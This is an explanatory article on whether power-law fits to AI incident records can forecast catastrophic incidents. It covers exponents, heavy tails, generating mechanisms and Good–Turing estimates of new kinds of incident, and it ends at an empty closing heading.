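# Power laws and the severity of AI incidents: can a fitted exponent forecast a catastrophe?

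## Power laws, rank-size plots and the forecasting question

A power law is a probability distribution in which an event's probability is inversely proportional to a fixed power of its size. Small events are common, large ones are rare, and no size is typical. Researchers have reported power laws for city populations, earthquake strength, war deaths and word frequency. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten.

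That straight line suggests a way to forecast disasters. Suppose someone plots the recorded incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) by the harm they did, and the small and medium ones fall on such a line. They could then easily extend the line past the worst incident so far and read off how often to expect one a thousand times worse. The question is whether that extrapolation is justified.

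People already extrapolate this way for other hazards. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Above that threshold, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so the post estimates a 0.2% annual chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extend a fitted line for cyberattacks and software failures to events a hundred times larger than the largest of 2020–2024, which they expect about once in 206 years.

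### Incidents, categories and severity

An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves the word for harm that has happened and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, also includes near misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Such databases gather their entries largely from news reports, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that one entry may cover a single case of harm or hundreds. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which merges records from several databases, counts a harmful event or continuous episode as one incident and treats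 any resulting lawsuits, fines or recalls as part of it.

Two quantities in a record of AI incidents could follow a power law. One is category size, the number of items in a category. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2019) describes such systems as tokens sorted into types. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, the type "the" has 14,934 tokens, and among US cities, the type New York has 8,622,698 tokens, one for each inhabitant. For AI, the types would be kinds of incident, such as a chatbot inventing a court ruling or a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, and the tokens would be the incidents of each kind. The other quantity is severity, the harm a single incident does, measured in deaths, money, people affected or a rating. A forecast of catastrophe concerns severity. The mathematics is the same for both quantities, so "size" can mean either one below.

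### Power laws and heavy tails

Most familiar measurements cluster around a typical value. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, takes human height as an example: the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The largest US city, by contrast, has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. A power law describes this second kind of quantity with the formula

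p(x) = C · x^(−α), for x ≥ x_min.

Here p(x) is the probability density at size x, so p(x) multiplied by the width of a narrow interval around x gives the share of events in that interval. The density exponent is α. The constant C just makes the shares add up to one, which is possible only if α is greater than 1.

The threshold x_min is needed because few real data sets follow a power law down to their smallest values. If the line for historical catastrophes continued below a death rate of 1%, events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity would occur about 0.2 times a year, but *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds a rate of only 0.08. An exponent therefore describes the events above some threshold and may be quite wrong for smaller ones.

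A power law has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large events falls more slowly than any exponential. If one event in ten reaches size 10 in an exponential distribution starting from zero, every further 10 units cut the probability by another factor of ten, so only one event in ten billion reaches size 100. In a power law with α = 2 and a threshold of 1, one event in ten also reaches size 10, but the probability falls by a factor of ten only when the size grows tenfold, so one event in a hundred reaches size 100. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, also has a heavy tail and can look straight on a rank-size plot over a limited range.

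A power law has the same shape at every scale. If incidents costing $2 million are a quarter as common as those costing $1 million, then incidents costing $2 billion are a quarter as common as those costing $1 billion. Newman proves that no other distribution has this property. It explains much of the appeal of extrapolation, because the formula has no size at which the pattern should stop. For the same reason, the formula is not evidence that the pattern continues.

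### Two plots and three exponents

Analysts usually plot the data in one of two ways. For a rank-size plot, they rank the events from largest to smallest and plot each event's size against its rank. For the other, they plot the share of events that are at least a given size, with size on the horizontal axis. On logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a downward-sloping straight line in both plots, but the slopes differ from each other and from α.

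The second plot is the easier one to derive. To find the share of events of size x or more, add up the density from x to infinity. Integrating x^(−α) raises the power by one, and the result is

P(size ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1)).

The absolute value of the slope is α − 1, the tail exponent. This is the exponent that matters for a forecast, because a forecast concerns events of at least a given size.

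The rank-size plot follows from one observation. If N events stand in order of size, then exactly r of them are at least as large as the event at rank r. The share of events that large is therefore r/N. Put r/N on the left of the formula above, write x_r for the size at rank r, and solve for it:

x_r = x_min · (N / r)^(1/(α − 1)).

Size thus falls with rank as a power law whose exponent, the rank exponent, is 1/(α − 1). The two plots are the same except that the axes are swapped, so the slope of one is the inverse of the slope of the other. Kawamura and Hatano, in *Models of universal power-law distributions*, state that the inverse of the rank exponent equals the tail exponent, which equals the density exponent minus one. For counts, which are whole numbers, Corral and colleagues show that the relation is exact only in the limit of large sizes. If word counts form a perfectly straight line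 on a rank-size plot, the plot of their distribution bends slightly at the small end.

Zipf's law is the case where size is proportional to 1/rank, so the second-largest item is half as large as the largest, and the third-largest is a third as large. In English texts, for example, "the" occurs about twice as often as "of". The rank exponent in Zipf's law is 1, so 1/(α − 1) = 1 and α = 2.

These distinctions are easy to lose because authors use the same words and letters for different things. Newman treats "Zipf's law" as another name for any power law, while Corral and colleagues write α for the rank exponent. If a reported "exponent of 2" is the density exponent, events at least ten times larger are ten times rarer. If it is the tail exponent, they are a hundred times rarer, and if it is the rank exponent, only about three times rarer. Specialists also confuse the exponents. Henderson and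 colleagues, with α = 1.74, print the tenfold ratio as 10^(−1.74), though their answer, 5.5 times rarer, comes from the tail exponent, 0.74.

### A worked example

A hypothetical record contains 1,000 incidents that each did at least $10,000 of damage. If α = 2, the tail exponent is 1, so each tenfold increase in damage leaves a tenth as many incidents. About 100 incidents reach $100,000, ten reach $1 million and one reaches $10 million. Extending the line to $1 billion gives 0.01 incidents, or about one in every hundred records of this size.

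If α = 3, the tail exponent is 2, and each tenfold increase in severity leaves a hundredth as many incidents. Ten incidents reach $100,000, and the chance that any reaches $1 million is about one in ten. A billion-dollar incident should appear once in ten million such records. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 100,000, although the records have the same number of incidents and the same threshold.

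Estimates of α for real data fall both above and below 2. Newman estimated α for twelve data sets, and the table lists five of them along with Zipf's law. The other columns are calculated from α using the formulas above.

| Quantity | Density exponent (α) | Tail exponent | Rank exponent | How much rarer a tenfold larger size is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in wars, relative to population | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 6 times |
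| Frequency of US family names | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 9 times |
| Zipf's law | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Frequency of words in *Moby Dick* | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 16 times |
| Populations of US cities | 2.30 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 20 times |
| Citations of scientific papers | 3.04 | 2.04 | 0.49 | 110 times |

Even word frequencies, the standard example of Zipf's law, have a fitted exponent somewhat above 2 in this sample. The difference between an exponent of 2 and one of 2.2 matters little over a single tenfold increase in size, but over five of them, from $10,000 to $1 billion, the higher exponent makes the forecast ten times lower.

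### When the mean or the variance is infinite

The density exponent α also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. The mean is the integral of size times density, which is proportional to x^(1 − α), from the threshold x_min to infinity. If α is greater than 2, the mean is x_min · (α − 1)/(α − 2). Otherwise it is infinite. The variance, which measures spread, involves the square of the size and is finite only if α is greater than 3. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) classifies risks by whether their mean and variance are finite, and places the losses from nuclear accidents, with a tail exponent near 0.7, in the group with no finite mean.

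Any actual record has a finite average, since it holds a finite number of finite events, but that average does not settle down as the record grows. Newman shows that the largest of n events tends to grow as n^(1/(α − 1)). When α is below 2, this is faster than n, so the few largest events come to dominate the total. With α = 1.8, the figure for wars, a record ten times as long would typically have an average about 1.8 times as high. An analyst who averaged the harm in the first few years of a record would probably get too low a figure and could not tell this from those years alone.

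When α is between 2 and 3, the average does settle as observations accumulate, but slowly. The usual formula for its margin of error fails because it relies on a finite variance. For ordinary data, a hundred times as many observations make the average ten times as precise. With α = 2.3, as for cities, the same increase makes it only about three times as precise.

Insurers have an interest in whether α is above or below 2. When α is exactly 2, every tenfold band of severity contributes equally to expected harm, so incidents with 1 to 10 deaths add as much in total as incidents with 10 million to 100 million. Below 2, the highest bands contribute most. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could become heavy-tailed in this way unless people make an effort to control the extreme risks. Selling more policies would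 then no longer help insurers, because each policy would add more exposure to catastrophe than its premium could cover.

Harm has an upper limit (deaths, for example, cannot exceed the number of people alive), so the true mean severity is finite whatever the exponent. But when α is 2 or less, the mean depends on where the power law stops holding, and that point lies beyond the events on record.

### Extending the line for language-model errors

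Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried a small version of the forecast on AI systems. Wang asked each of 21 open-weight language models (models anyone can download) 10,000 factual questions and had other models rate the errors on a severity scale that ended at 4, for confident fabrication. Wang then borrowed a method from seismology, where the logarithm of the number of earthquakes falls in a straight line as magnitude rises. Wang fitted such a line to each model's errors on easy questions and extended it to predict how many severe errors, rated 3 or more, the model would make on hard ones.

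The predictions ranked the models better than chance, but their rank correlation of 0.44 was well short of the 0.75 that Wang had set in advance as the threshold for success. The predicted counts were worse, with only 4 of the 21 within a factor of 1.5 of the true count and 17 too low. They missed because errors at every level of severity were more frequent on hard questions than on easy ones, and the size of that increase could not be predicted from the easy-question results. The slopes for the two sets of questions were, on average, almost identical. The severity scale has only eight steps above zero and a fixed top, so the experiment cannot show what happens in an open-ended tail. A pure power law was also not the best fit for any of the models.

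## Why the sizes of words, species and other categories follow power laws

An analyst can fit a slope, as Wang did for language-model errors, without knowing what produced it. Extending the line beyond the data is riskier because it assumes that the same process operates at those sizes too. Researchers have looked for processes that produce power laws mainly in category sizes, such as the frequencies of words, the numbers of species in genera and the populations of cities. Some of their explanations have analogues for severity.

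### Growth in proportion to size

In 1922 the botanist John Willis and the statistician Udny Yule reported that the number of species per genus of flowering plants follows a power law. Yule published an explanation in 1925, and Newman gives a modern derivation. Suppose every species is equally likely to split in two and none dies out. A genus with 20 species then gains new ones ten times as fast as a genus with two. Occasionally a new species differs so much from its relatives that it starts a new genus. Let m be the number of new species that join existing genera for each one that starts a new genus.

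When there are n genera, they contain n(m + 1) species in all, so a genus with k species gains the next one with probability k/(n(m + 1)). Before another genus appears, m species join existing genera. Write p_k for the share of genera with k species once these shares have settled down. During one such round, m·k·p_k/(m + 1) genera grow from size k to size k + 1, and m(k − 1)·p_(k−1)/(m + 1) genera grow into size k from below. The total number of genera rises by one per round, so the number with k species must rise by p_k:

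p_k = m/(m + 1) · [(k − 1)·p_(k−1) − k·p_k].

Solving for the ratio of neighbouring shares gives

p_k / p_(k−1) = (k − 1)/(k + 1 + 1/m).

For large k this ratio is about 1 − (2 + 1/m)/k. A power law k^(−α) falls by a factor of about 1 − α/k from one whole number to the next, so the density exponent is

α = 2 + 1/m.

Flowering plants have about three species per genus, which makes m about 2 and α about 2.5. Willis and Yule's data give α = 2.5 ± 0.1. But Newman thinks the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the model leaves out the extinction of species and genera.

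Herbert Simon applied the same idea to words in 1955. He assumed that a writer reuses words in proportion to how often they have already appeared and occasionally introduces a new one. If one word in ten is new, m is 9 and α is 2.11. As new words become rarer, α approaches 2, the value for Zipf's law. Other researchers have adapted the process to citations and web links by adding parameters. These parameters let users fit the model to many exponents, so a match with an observed exponent is weak evidence for the model. For example, papers start with no citations, so the model has to give each one a head start, and Newman finds that it matches the observed exponent of about 3 only if the head start is worth about 8.6 citations.

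Cities also shrink, so they need a different version of the explanation. Xavier Gabaix proposed in 1999 that each city grows or shrinks by a random percentage that does not depend on its size. Saichev, Malevergne and Sornette point out in *Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions* (2008) that this assumption alone leads to a log-normal distribution. To get a power law, Gabaix had to add something that keeps small cities from shrinking further.

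Kawamura and Hatano simulated a simple model of this kind with 10,000 cities. At each step, they picked a city at random and raised or lowered its population by a fixed fraction a, with equal odds, but cancelled any loss that would take it below a minimum. The tail exponent b is then the positive solution of

½(1 + a)^b + ½(1 − a)^b = 1.

This equation holds when b = 1, whatever the value of a, so Zipf's law appears whether populations change by 10% or 90% at a time. But Zipf's law depends on gains and losses being equal. If a gain is 35% and a loss is 50%, the corresponding equation gives a tail exponent of about 1.8, and a city ten times larger is about 60 times rarer instead of ten times rarer.

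Saichev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for companies that appear, grow and fail at random times. Zipf's law holds only if growth and decline cancel out on average, and they know of no economic law that makes this happen. Otherwise, the exponent depends on how fast companies grow, how often new ones appear and how often they fail.

These rates can change over time, and so can the exponent. Chaves (2026), in *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry*, fitted power laws to the larger cities in twelve Brazilian censuses. The density exponent fell from 3.61 in 1872 to 2.28 in 2022, so a city ten times larger was about 400 times rarer in the first census but only 19 times rarer in the last. The minimum city size used in the fits also varied, from about 20,000 to 103,000 inhabitants. Even a perfect fit to the 1872 census would have implied that cities as large as today's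 largest were almost impossible.

### Harm that spreads

A computer worm grows in proportion to its size, since every infected machine can infect others. Newman describes an argument by Reed and Hughes about groups that grow exponentially and die at random times, and it applies to worms too. Suppose that an outbreak grows as e^(gt) and that defenders stop outbreaks at a constant rate s, so that a share e^(−st) of them is still growing at time t. An outbreak reaches size x at time ln(x)/g, so

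P(size ≥ x) = e^(−s·ln(x)/g) = x^(−s/g).

The tail exponent is s/g, the rate at which defenders stop outbreaks divided by the rate at which outbreaks grow. If a worm doubles every hour and defenders stop half of the surviving outbreaks every hour, the exponent is 1. If attackers then build worms that double every half hour, the exponent drops to 0.5, and an outbreak ten times larger is only about three times rarer, rather than ten times rarer. Records of the slower worms would show no sign of this change.

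A flaw in an AI model could spread the same way if developers copy the model and others build on the copies. In both cases, growth must slow once few vulnerable machines or users remain, so the power law has an upper limit.

Cascading outages resemble another model in Newman's review, in which trees sprout at random on a grid and lightning occasionally burns a tree along with every tree connected to it. Fires stay small while trees are sparse, but when trees fill about 59% of the squares, connected clusters of all sizes exist, and their sizes follow a power law. Growth and fire together keep the forest near this density. A power grid or a set of linked AI services might likewise drift toward a state in which one failure can bring down any number of others. However, no fire in the model can be larger than the grid, and the largest real wildfires on US federal land seem to be rarer than a power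 law would predict. Newman also considers the evidence for a power law in electrical blackouts too weak to include.

### Random typing

One explanation of word frequencies is random typing, which involves no growth. In 1957 the psychologist George Miller imagined someone typing at random, with an 18% chance of hitting the space bar and the remaining 82% split equally among the 26 letters. Any string of letters between two spaces counts as a word. Benoit Mandelbrot's earlier work on information theory contained much the same argument, according to *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (Perline and Perline, 2015).

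Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each particular word 26/0.82, or about 32, times less probable. These two factors are nearly equal, so frequency is almost inversely proportional to rank. The rank exponent is ln(26/0.82)/ln 26 = 1.06, which corresponds to α = 1.94. Perline and Perline prove that the rank exponent approaches 1 as the alphabet grows, even if some letters are more probable than others. If words also have a maximum length, the middle of the distribution becomes roughly log-normal, while the most frequent words still follow a power law.

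Random typing gives an exponent close to that of real texts, but its assumptions are unrealistic. Most strings of letters are not words, and Newman points out that the number of distinct words does not keep growing exponentially with their length. In *Moby Dick* it rises and then falls. Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf’s word frequency law in natural language*, objects that how often people use a word depends systematically on its meaning, even across languages, and the random-typing model does not include meaning.

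The random-typing explanation does not carry over to harm. Its algebra is similar to that of the worm, with one exponential growing as another shrinks, but the growing one is the number of possible strings of letters, and nothing about the damage from an accident corresponds to that number.

### Mixing over a hidden variable

A mixture of groups can follow a power law even if none of the groups does. Suppose a text contains ten words that each make up 1% of it, 100 words that each make up 0.1% and 1,000 words that each make up 0.01%. No single group follows a power law, because all its words are equally frequent. Across all the words, frequency falls tenfold each time the rank rises about tenfold. This is Zipf's law, except that frequency falls in steps rather than smoothly. The groups differ in a hidden variable, one that the ranking leaves out.

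Schwab and colleagues (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, showed that hidden variables can produce Zipf's law in this way without precisely chosen parameters. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, extended the result to a wider class of data, including words. The law holds exactly when a word picked at random from a text is equally likely to come from any frequency band of a given width on a logarithmic scale. A band whose words are ten times rarer must then contain ten times as many distinct words to fill the same share of the text. In practice the spread of frequencies must be broad but need not be very even.

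They propose that the hidden variable for words is the part of speech. There are only a few conjunctions, such as "and", and they are common, while there are many nouns and most are rare. All words plotted together followed Zipf's law, but no single part of speech did, except perhaps verbs. Part of speech accounted for 58% of the variance in the logarithm of word frequency. Random typing is another case of mixing, with word length as the hidden variable, because Miller's words of any one length are all equally frequent.

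Mixing over a hidden variable does not fully explain every case. Aitchison and colleagues considered sequence length as the hidden variable in 14 sets of antibody sequences from zebrafish. Length explained less than half of the variance in 12 of them, and Zipf's law held even among sequences of the same length, so mixing sequences of different lengths was not the main cause. For words, Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, found in a computer model that the law appeared only when words differed both in word class and in how specific their meanings were.

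Mixing could produce a power law in the harm from AI incidents because some AI systems have far more users than others. Suppose 1,000 systems have 1,000 users each, 100 have 10,000, ten have 100,000 and one has a million. If each system fails once a year and the failure affects all of its users, the number of people affected per failure follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 1, even though each system's failures are all the same size.

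But mixing produces a power law less reliably for harm than for words. A broad range of word frequencies comes close to Zipf's law because rare words must be numerous to fill their share of a text. No similar constraint links the number of AI systems to how many users each one has. In the example, the straight line comes entirely from the assumed user numbers, and it ends at a million. A failure that affects ten million people would require a larger system, and a forecaster cannot learn from records of past failures whether anyone will build one.

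### Categories that people draw

People draw up the categories in an incident database, so these categories are more like the headings of a library catalogue than like species. Categories made by people also differ enormously in size. *On power law distributions in large-scale taxonomies* (Babbar, Metzig and colleagues) studies the Open Directory Project, a web directory that sorted websites into tens of thousands of categories, and models how power laws could emerge as it grew. *Comparative classifier evaluation for web-scale taxonomies using power law* (Babbar, Partalas and colleagues) notes that earlier work had found power-law category sizes at every level of the directory's hierarchy.

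Repeatedly dividing things into categories may be enough to produce this pattern. The model in *A Theory of Taxonomy* (D'Amico, Rabadan and Kleban, 2016) starts with one category, splits it in two, then keeps splitting a randomly chosen category until there are enough. It then assigns items to the categories at random, with a lower chance for categories that took more splits to create. Its only inputs are the numbers of items and categories, and it has no adjustable parameters. Even so, it usually matched real classifications better than a log-normal curve fitted to the data. These included classifications of library books, patients' illnesses and the New York transit system's lost property. The model did worse than the log-normal for the populations of German cities and US counties, which are not hierarchical classifications.

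When most categories contain plenty of items, the distribution in this model is approximately log-normal, because repeated splitting multiplies many random fractions and the logarithm of such a product tends toward a bell curve. Even so, the model and many of the data sets look very close to a power law over a wide range of ranks. Harm may also be such a product. If the damage from an incident equals the number of people exposed, times the share of them harmed, times the damage per person harmed, and each of these depends on further factors, its distribution could be log-normal. A power law fitted to the recorded incidents would then overestimate the chance of a catastrophe.

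### How straight the lines are

For word frequencies, Piantadosi uses a version of Zipf's law in which frequency is proportional to 1/(rank + 2.7). This curve flattens at the top, so the most frequent word is about 28 times as common as the hundredth, compared with 100 times under the original Zipf's law. Extending the line upward from the middle of the ranking would therefore overestimate the size of the largest category.

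The usual plots also make the pattern look neater than it is. Even if all words were equally common, some would occur more often than others in any sample by chance, and ranking them by those same counts would create a downward slope. Piantadosi avoided this error by randomly splitting the word counts from a large collection of American English, then using one half for the ranks and the other for the frequencies. Word frequencies still deviated systematically from the curve, even among the 25 most frequent words.

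A second bend appears among rare words. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion into the Adjacent Possible* reports a rank exponent of about 1 for common words in the Gutenberg collection of books and above 2 for very rare ones. Beyond the bend, a word ten times further down the ranking is more than 100 times rarer, instead of ten times. According to *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech*, some researchers attribute the bend to a split between a core vocabulary and an almost unlimited specialised one, while others attribute it to the mixing of different texts. The fit also varies among single texts. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts, and the most successful version passed the statistical test for just over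 40% of them.

Baek, Bernhardsson and Minnhagen (2011), in *Zipf's law unzipped*, found curves instead of straight lines in all six of their data sets, which covered US counties, French communes, American and Korean family names, and the words of two novelists. The name data differ greatly, with about 242 million Americans sharing some 152,000 names and 46 million Koreans sharing 244. Baek and colleagues fit all six data sets with a power law multiplied by an exponential, which makes the largest sizes rarer than a power law alone would. In their model the exponent also depends on the total number of items and the size of the largest group, so simply collecting more data can change it.

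### One line, many causes

Piantadosi lists more than a dozen derivations of Zipf's law and concludes that an explanation's ability to derive the law is very weak evidence that the explanation is correct. Researchers would have to test the assumptions of each explanation separately, and few have done so.

Corominas-Murtra and Solé (2010), in *Universality of Zipf's Law*, argue instead from a similar list that if ten such different mechanisms lead to the same exponent, some more general property must be at work. They derive Zipf's law for growing systems that have no fixed number of possible states and remain between order and disorder. They also note that words, cities and companies have kept the same pattern for decades or even centuries. If they are right, a forecaster might be able to trust the fitted power law without knowing its cause.

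The derivation does not justify that trust, because it assumes that a system keeps its basic statistical properties as it grows, and this assumption is in doubt for AI incidents. The derivation also yields only a rank exponent of 1, whereas the exponents for wars, citations and Brazilian cities differ from 1, and the one for Brazilian cities changed greatly over 150 years.

Suppose that AI incidents affecting up to a million people form a straight line on a log-log plot, with a tail exponent of 1. If incident sizes reflect how many users each system has, the line ends at the user count of the largest system. If the incidents come from something that spreads, the line may continue until no vulnerable machines are left, and it becomes less steep if the attacks speed up. If harm depends on many factors multiplied together, the line is part of a log-normal curve and will bend downward. All three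 processes could produce nearly the same record up to a million people, but they imply very different chances of an incident that affects a hundred million. Because a power-law fit does not identify the process behind the data, it is not enough to establish that the line continues.

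## Incidents per category and harm per incident

Even if the number of AI incidents of each kind follows Zipf's law, their severity can have any distribution at all.

### Equal counts, unequal harm

A rank-size plot of incident categories gives no information about what the incidents cost. Suppose a record follows Zipf's law, with 600 cases of chatbots inventing court rulings and 300 of driverless cars hitting something. If every incident costs $10,000, severity has no tail, and even a much longer record will never contain a million-dollar incident. If only the crash costs follow a power law that starts at $10,000 and has a tail exponent of 1, about three of the 300 crashes will cost at least $1 million. If the chatbot cases have this tail instead, and every crash costs $10,000, about six incidents will cost that much. The plot is the same in all three cases, and adding categories with 200,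 150 and 120 incidents would only extend its straight line.

Among natural disasters, too, the most frequent types are not the deadliest. *#DRRday*, a United Nations press release (McClean, 2020), reports that floods and storms made up 72% of the 7,348 major disasters recorded from 2000 to 2019, but earthquakes and tsunamis killed more people than any other natural hazard. Two events, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, caused about 36% of the 1.23 million deaths. *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the annual review of the same database, EM-DAT, lists 358 disasters for 2025. Two earthquakes, in Myanmar and Afghanistan, caused about 36% of that year's deaths.

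*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. More than half, 285, are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only five of these involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of these involved real harm. The registry counts a whole attack campaign as one record, so a category's share of the records does not measure its share of the people affected.

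### The chance of a new kind

Category sizes do help to predict whether the next incident will be of a kind that nobody has recorded before. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of incidents).

To see why the estimate works, imagine removing one incident from the record at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its kind is new to the remaining record only if no other incident shares it. The chance of picking such an incident is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of incidents, which is the estimate. If incidents are independent draws from a fixed mix of kinds, the estimate from n incidents therefore equals, on average, the chance of a new kind after n − 1 incidents.

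In an invented record of 500 AI incidents, 20 of the 40 kinds of incident occur only once. The estimated chance that incident 501 is of a new kind is therefore 20/500, or 4%. An analyst who treated the 40 kinds as a complete list would put that chance at zero.

Software testers already use this method. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each automatically generated test as an animal caught by an ecologist, and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. When a long run of tests has found no vulnerability, the chance that the next test reveals a new species measures the remaining risk. Böhme checked the estimates on six security-critical programs over 8.2 months of testing in total and found reasonably low bias and high precision, even though the testing tool chose new inputs based on earlier ones. However, the mix of AI incidents changes as developers release new systems, while a tester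 keeps sampling the same program.

The estimate is unreliable when there are few observations. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%. The true chance is 21%, but the estimate would have been 13% if two meanings had occurred once, and 27% if four had. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error for n observations is about 0.61/n in the worst case. This corresponds to a typical error of 20 percentage points for 15 observations and 3.5 points for 500 incidents.

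An error of 3.5 percentage points is large if the true chance is only 1%. Ideally, the ratio of the estimate to the true chance would approach 1 as the record grows. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can guarantee this for every possible mix of kinds, but *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the Good–Turing estimate achieves it when the probabilities of the rarer kinds fall off roughly as a power law with a rank exponent above 1. A Zipf-like pattern in incident counts would therefore help forecast new kinds of incident, but not the size of a disaster.

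### How the number of kinds grows

The Good–Turing estimate covers only the next incident. To look further ahead, write Φ₁ for the number of kinds seen once, Φ₂ for the number seen twice, and so on. If the record is about to grow by t times its present length, the Good–Toulmin formula gives the expected number of new kinds:

t·Φ₁ − t²·Φ₂ + t³·Φ₃ − …

For the next 100 incidents in the invented record, t is 0.2, and the formula gives 4 − 0.2 + 0.02, or about 3.8 new kinds. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula performs well until the record has doubled but can become unstable after that. The instability arises because the powers of t grow rapidly once t exceeds 1. For 1,500 more incidents, t is 3, and if the most common kind has 300 incidents, its term alone is 3³⁰⁰, a number with 144 digits.

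Longer extrapolations need an assumption about the shape of the growth curve. Heaps' law, which researchers first observed in texts, makes the number of distinct words proportional to a power of the text's length. For incidents, with K kinds among n incidents, it becomes

K ∝ n^λ,

where λ is usually below 1, so that new kinds keep appearing but ever more slowly. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, derive this from a power law in category sizes. Let z be the rank exponent. The rarest kind, at rank K, has about one incident, so the most common kind must have about K^z. Adding up all the kinds gives

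n ≈ K^z · (1 + 2^(−z) + 3^(−z) + … + K^(−z)).

If z is greater than 1, the sum in brackets approaches a constant. The number of incidents, n, then grows as K^z, so λ is 1/z. If z is less than 1, the sum grows as K^(1−z), so n is proportional to K and λ is 1. Under Zipf's law, z is 1, the sum is roughly the logarithm of K, and the curve is not quite a power law. In that case, 500 incidents would include about 107 kinds, and 5,000 incidents would include about 755, or seven times as many.

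Since 1/z equals α − 1, λ equals the tail exponent of the category sizes whenever that exponent is below 1. λ is unrelated to the tail exponent of severity, although both describe the same incidents and an analyst might easily use one in place of the other.

The invented record is enough for a rough estimate of λ. Under Heaps' law, the number of kinds grows by λK/n per incident, and under the Good–Turing estimate it grows by Φ₁/n. Setting these equal gives λ = Φ₁/K, the share of kinds seen only once. Here that is 20/40 = 0.5. When the record reaches 2,000 incidents, four times its present length, it should contain 80 kinds, twice as many as now, and the chance that the next incident is of a new kind will have fallen from 4% to 2%. If Heaps' law continues to hold, new kinds will keep appearing however long the record gets, and at 50,000 incidents there should be 400 kinds, with one incident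 in 250 still of a new kind.

Lü and colleagues tested the relation on 35 data sets, including words in books, keywords in scientific journals and confirmed cases of H1N1 influenza. The number of kinds grew roughly as λ = 1/z predicts, and a version of the formula that accounts for each data set's limited size did better in 34 of them.

Other researchers dispute how general the relation is. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* limits it to rare items in long sequences and argues that one law does not follow from the other in general. *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) shows that when category sizes follow an exact power law, the growth curve of a random sample bends on logarithmic axes. *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) treats the words of a text as independent draws, as the earlier derivations also seem to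 do. AI incidents are often not independent, because one faulty model can cause a burst of similar failures. The derivation by Lü and colleagues also needs a stable exponent, which the model of Baek and colleagues does not provide. These objections matter little for the next hundred incidents in the example but a great deal for the figure of 400 kinds.

### How finely the taxonomy divides

All of these estimates depend on what counts as a kind. An analyst could sort the same 500 incidents under eight broad headings, such as "chatbot gives false information", each with at least six incidents. Because no heading would contain only one incident, the estimated chance of a new kind would be zero. Another analyst might also separate the incidents by product, country and type of victim, giving 200 kinds, 125 of which occur once, and an estimate of 25%. If every incident counted as its own kind,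 the estimate would be 100%. Each figure is a valid estimate of the chance that the next incident will not fit the list of kinds used to calculate it.

Decisions about what counts as one incident have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database sometimes gives closely related events a single title when news coverage treats them as one story. Suppose one of the 40 kinds in the invented record consists of 30 related failures, and an editor merges them into one entry. The record shrinks to 471 incidents and the merged kind now appears only once, so the estimate rises from 4% to 4.5% even though the underlying failures are the same.

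Analysts should therefore settle the list of kinds of incident and the merging rules before they count. The list should also suit the decision it will inform, and existing taxonomies of AI harm may not. A regulator might treat two incidents as the same kind if the same safeguard would have prevented both. The estimate would then be the chance that the next incident gets past every safeguard designed for earlier ones. It would still not measure severity, since an incident of a new kind could be a mislabelled photograph or a failed power grid.

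### A rare kind with a heavier tail

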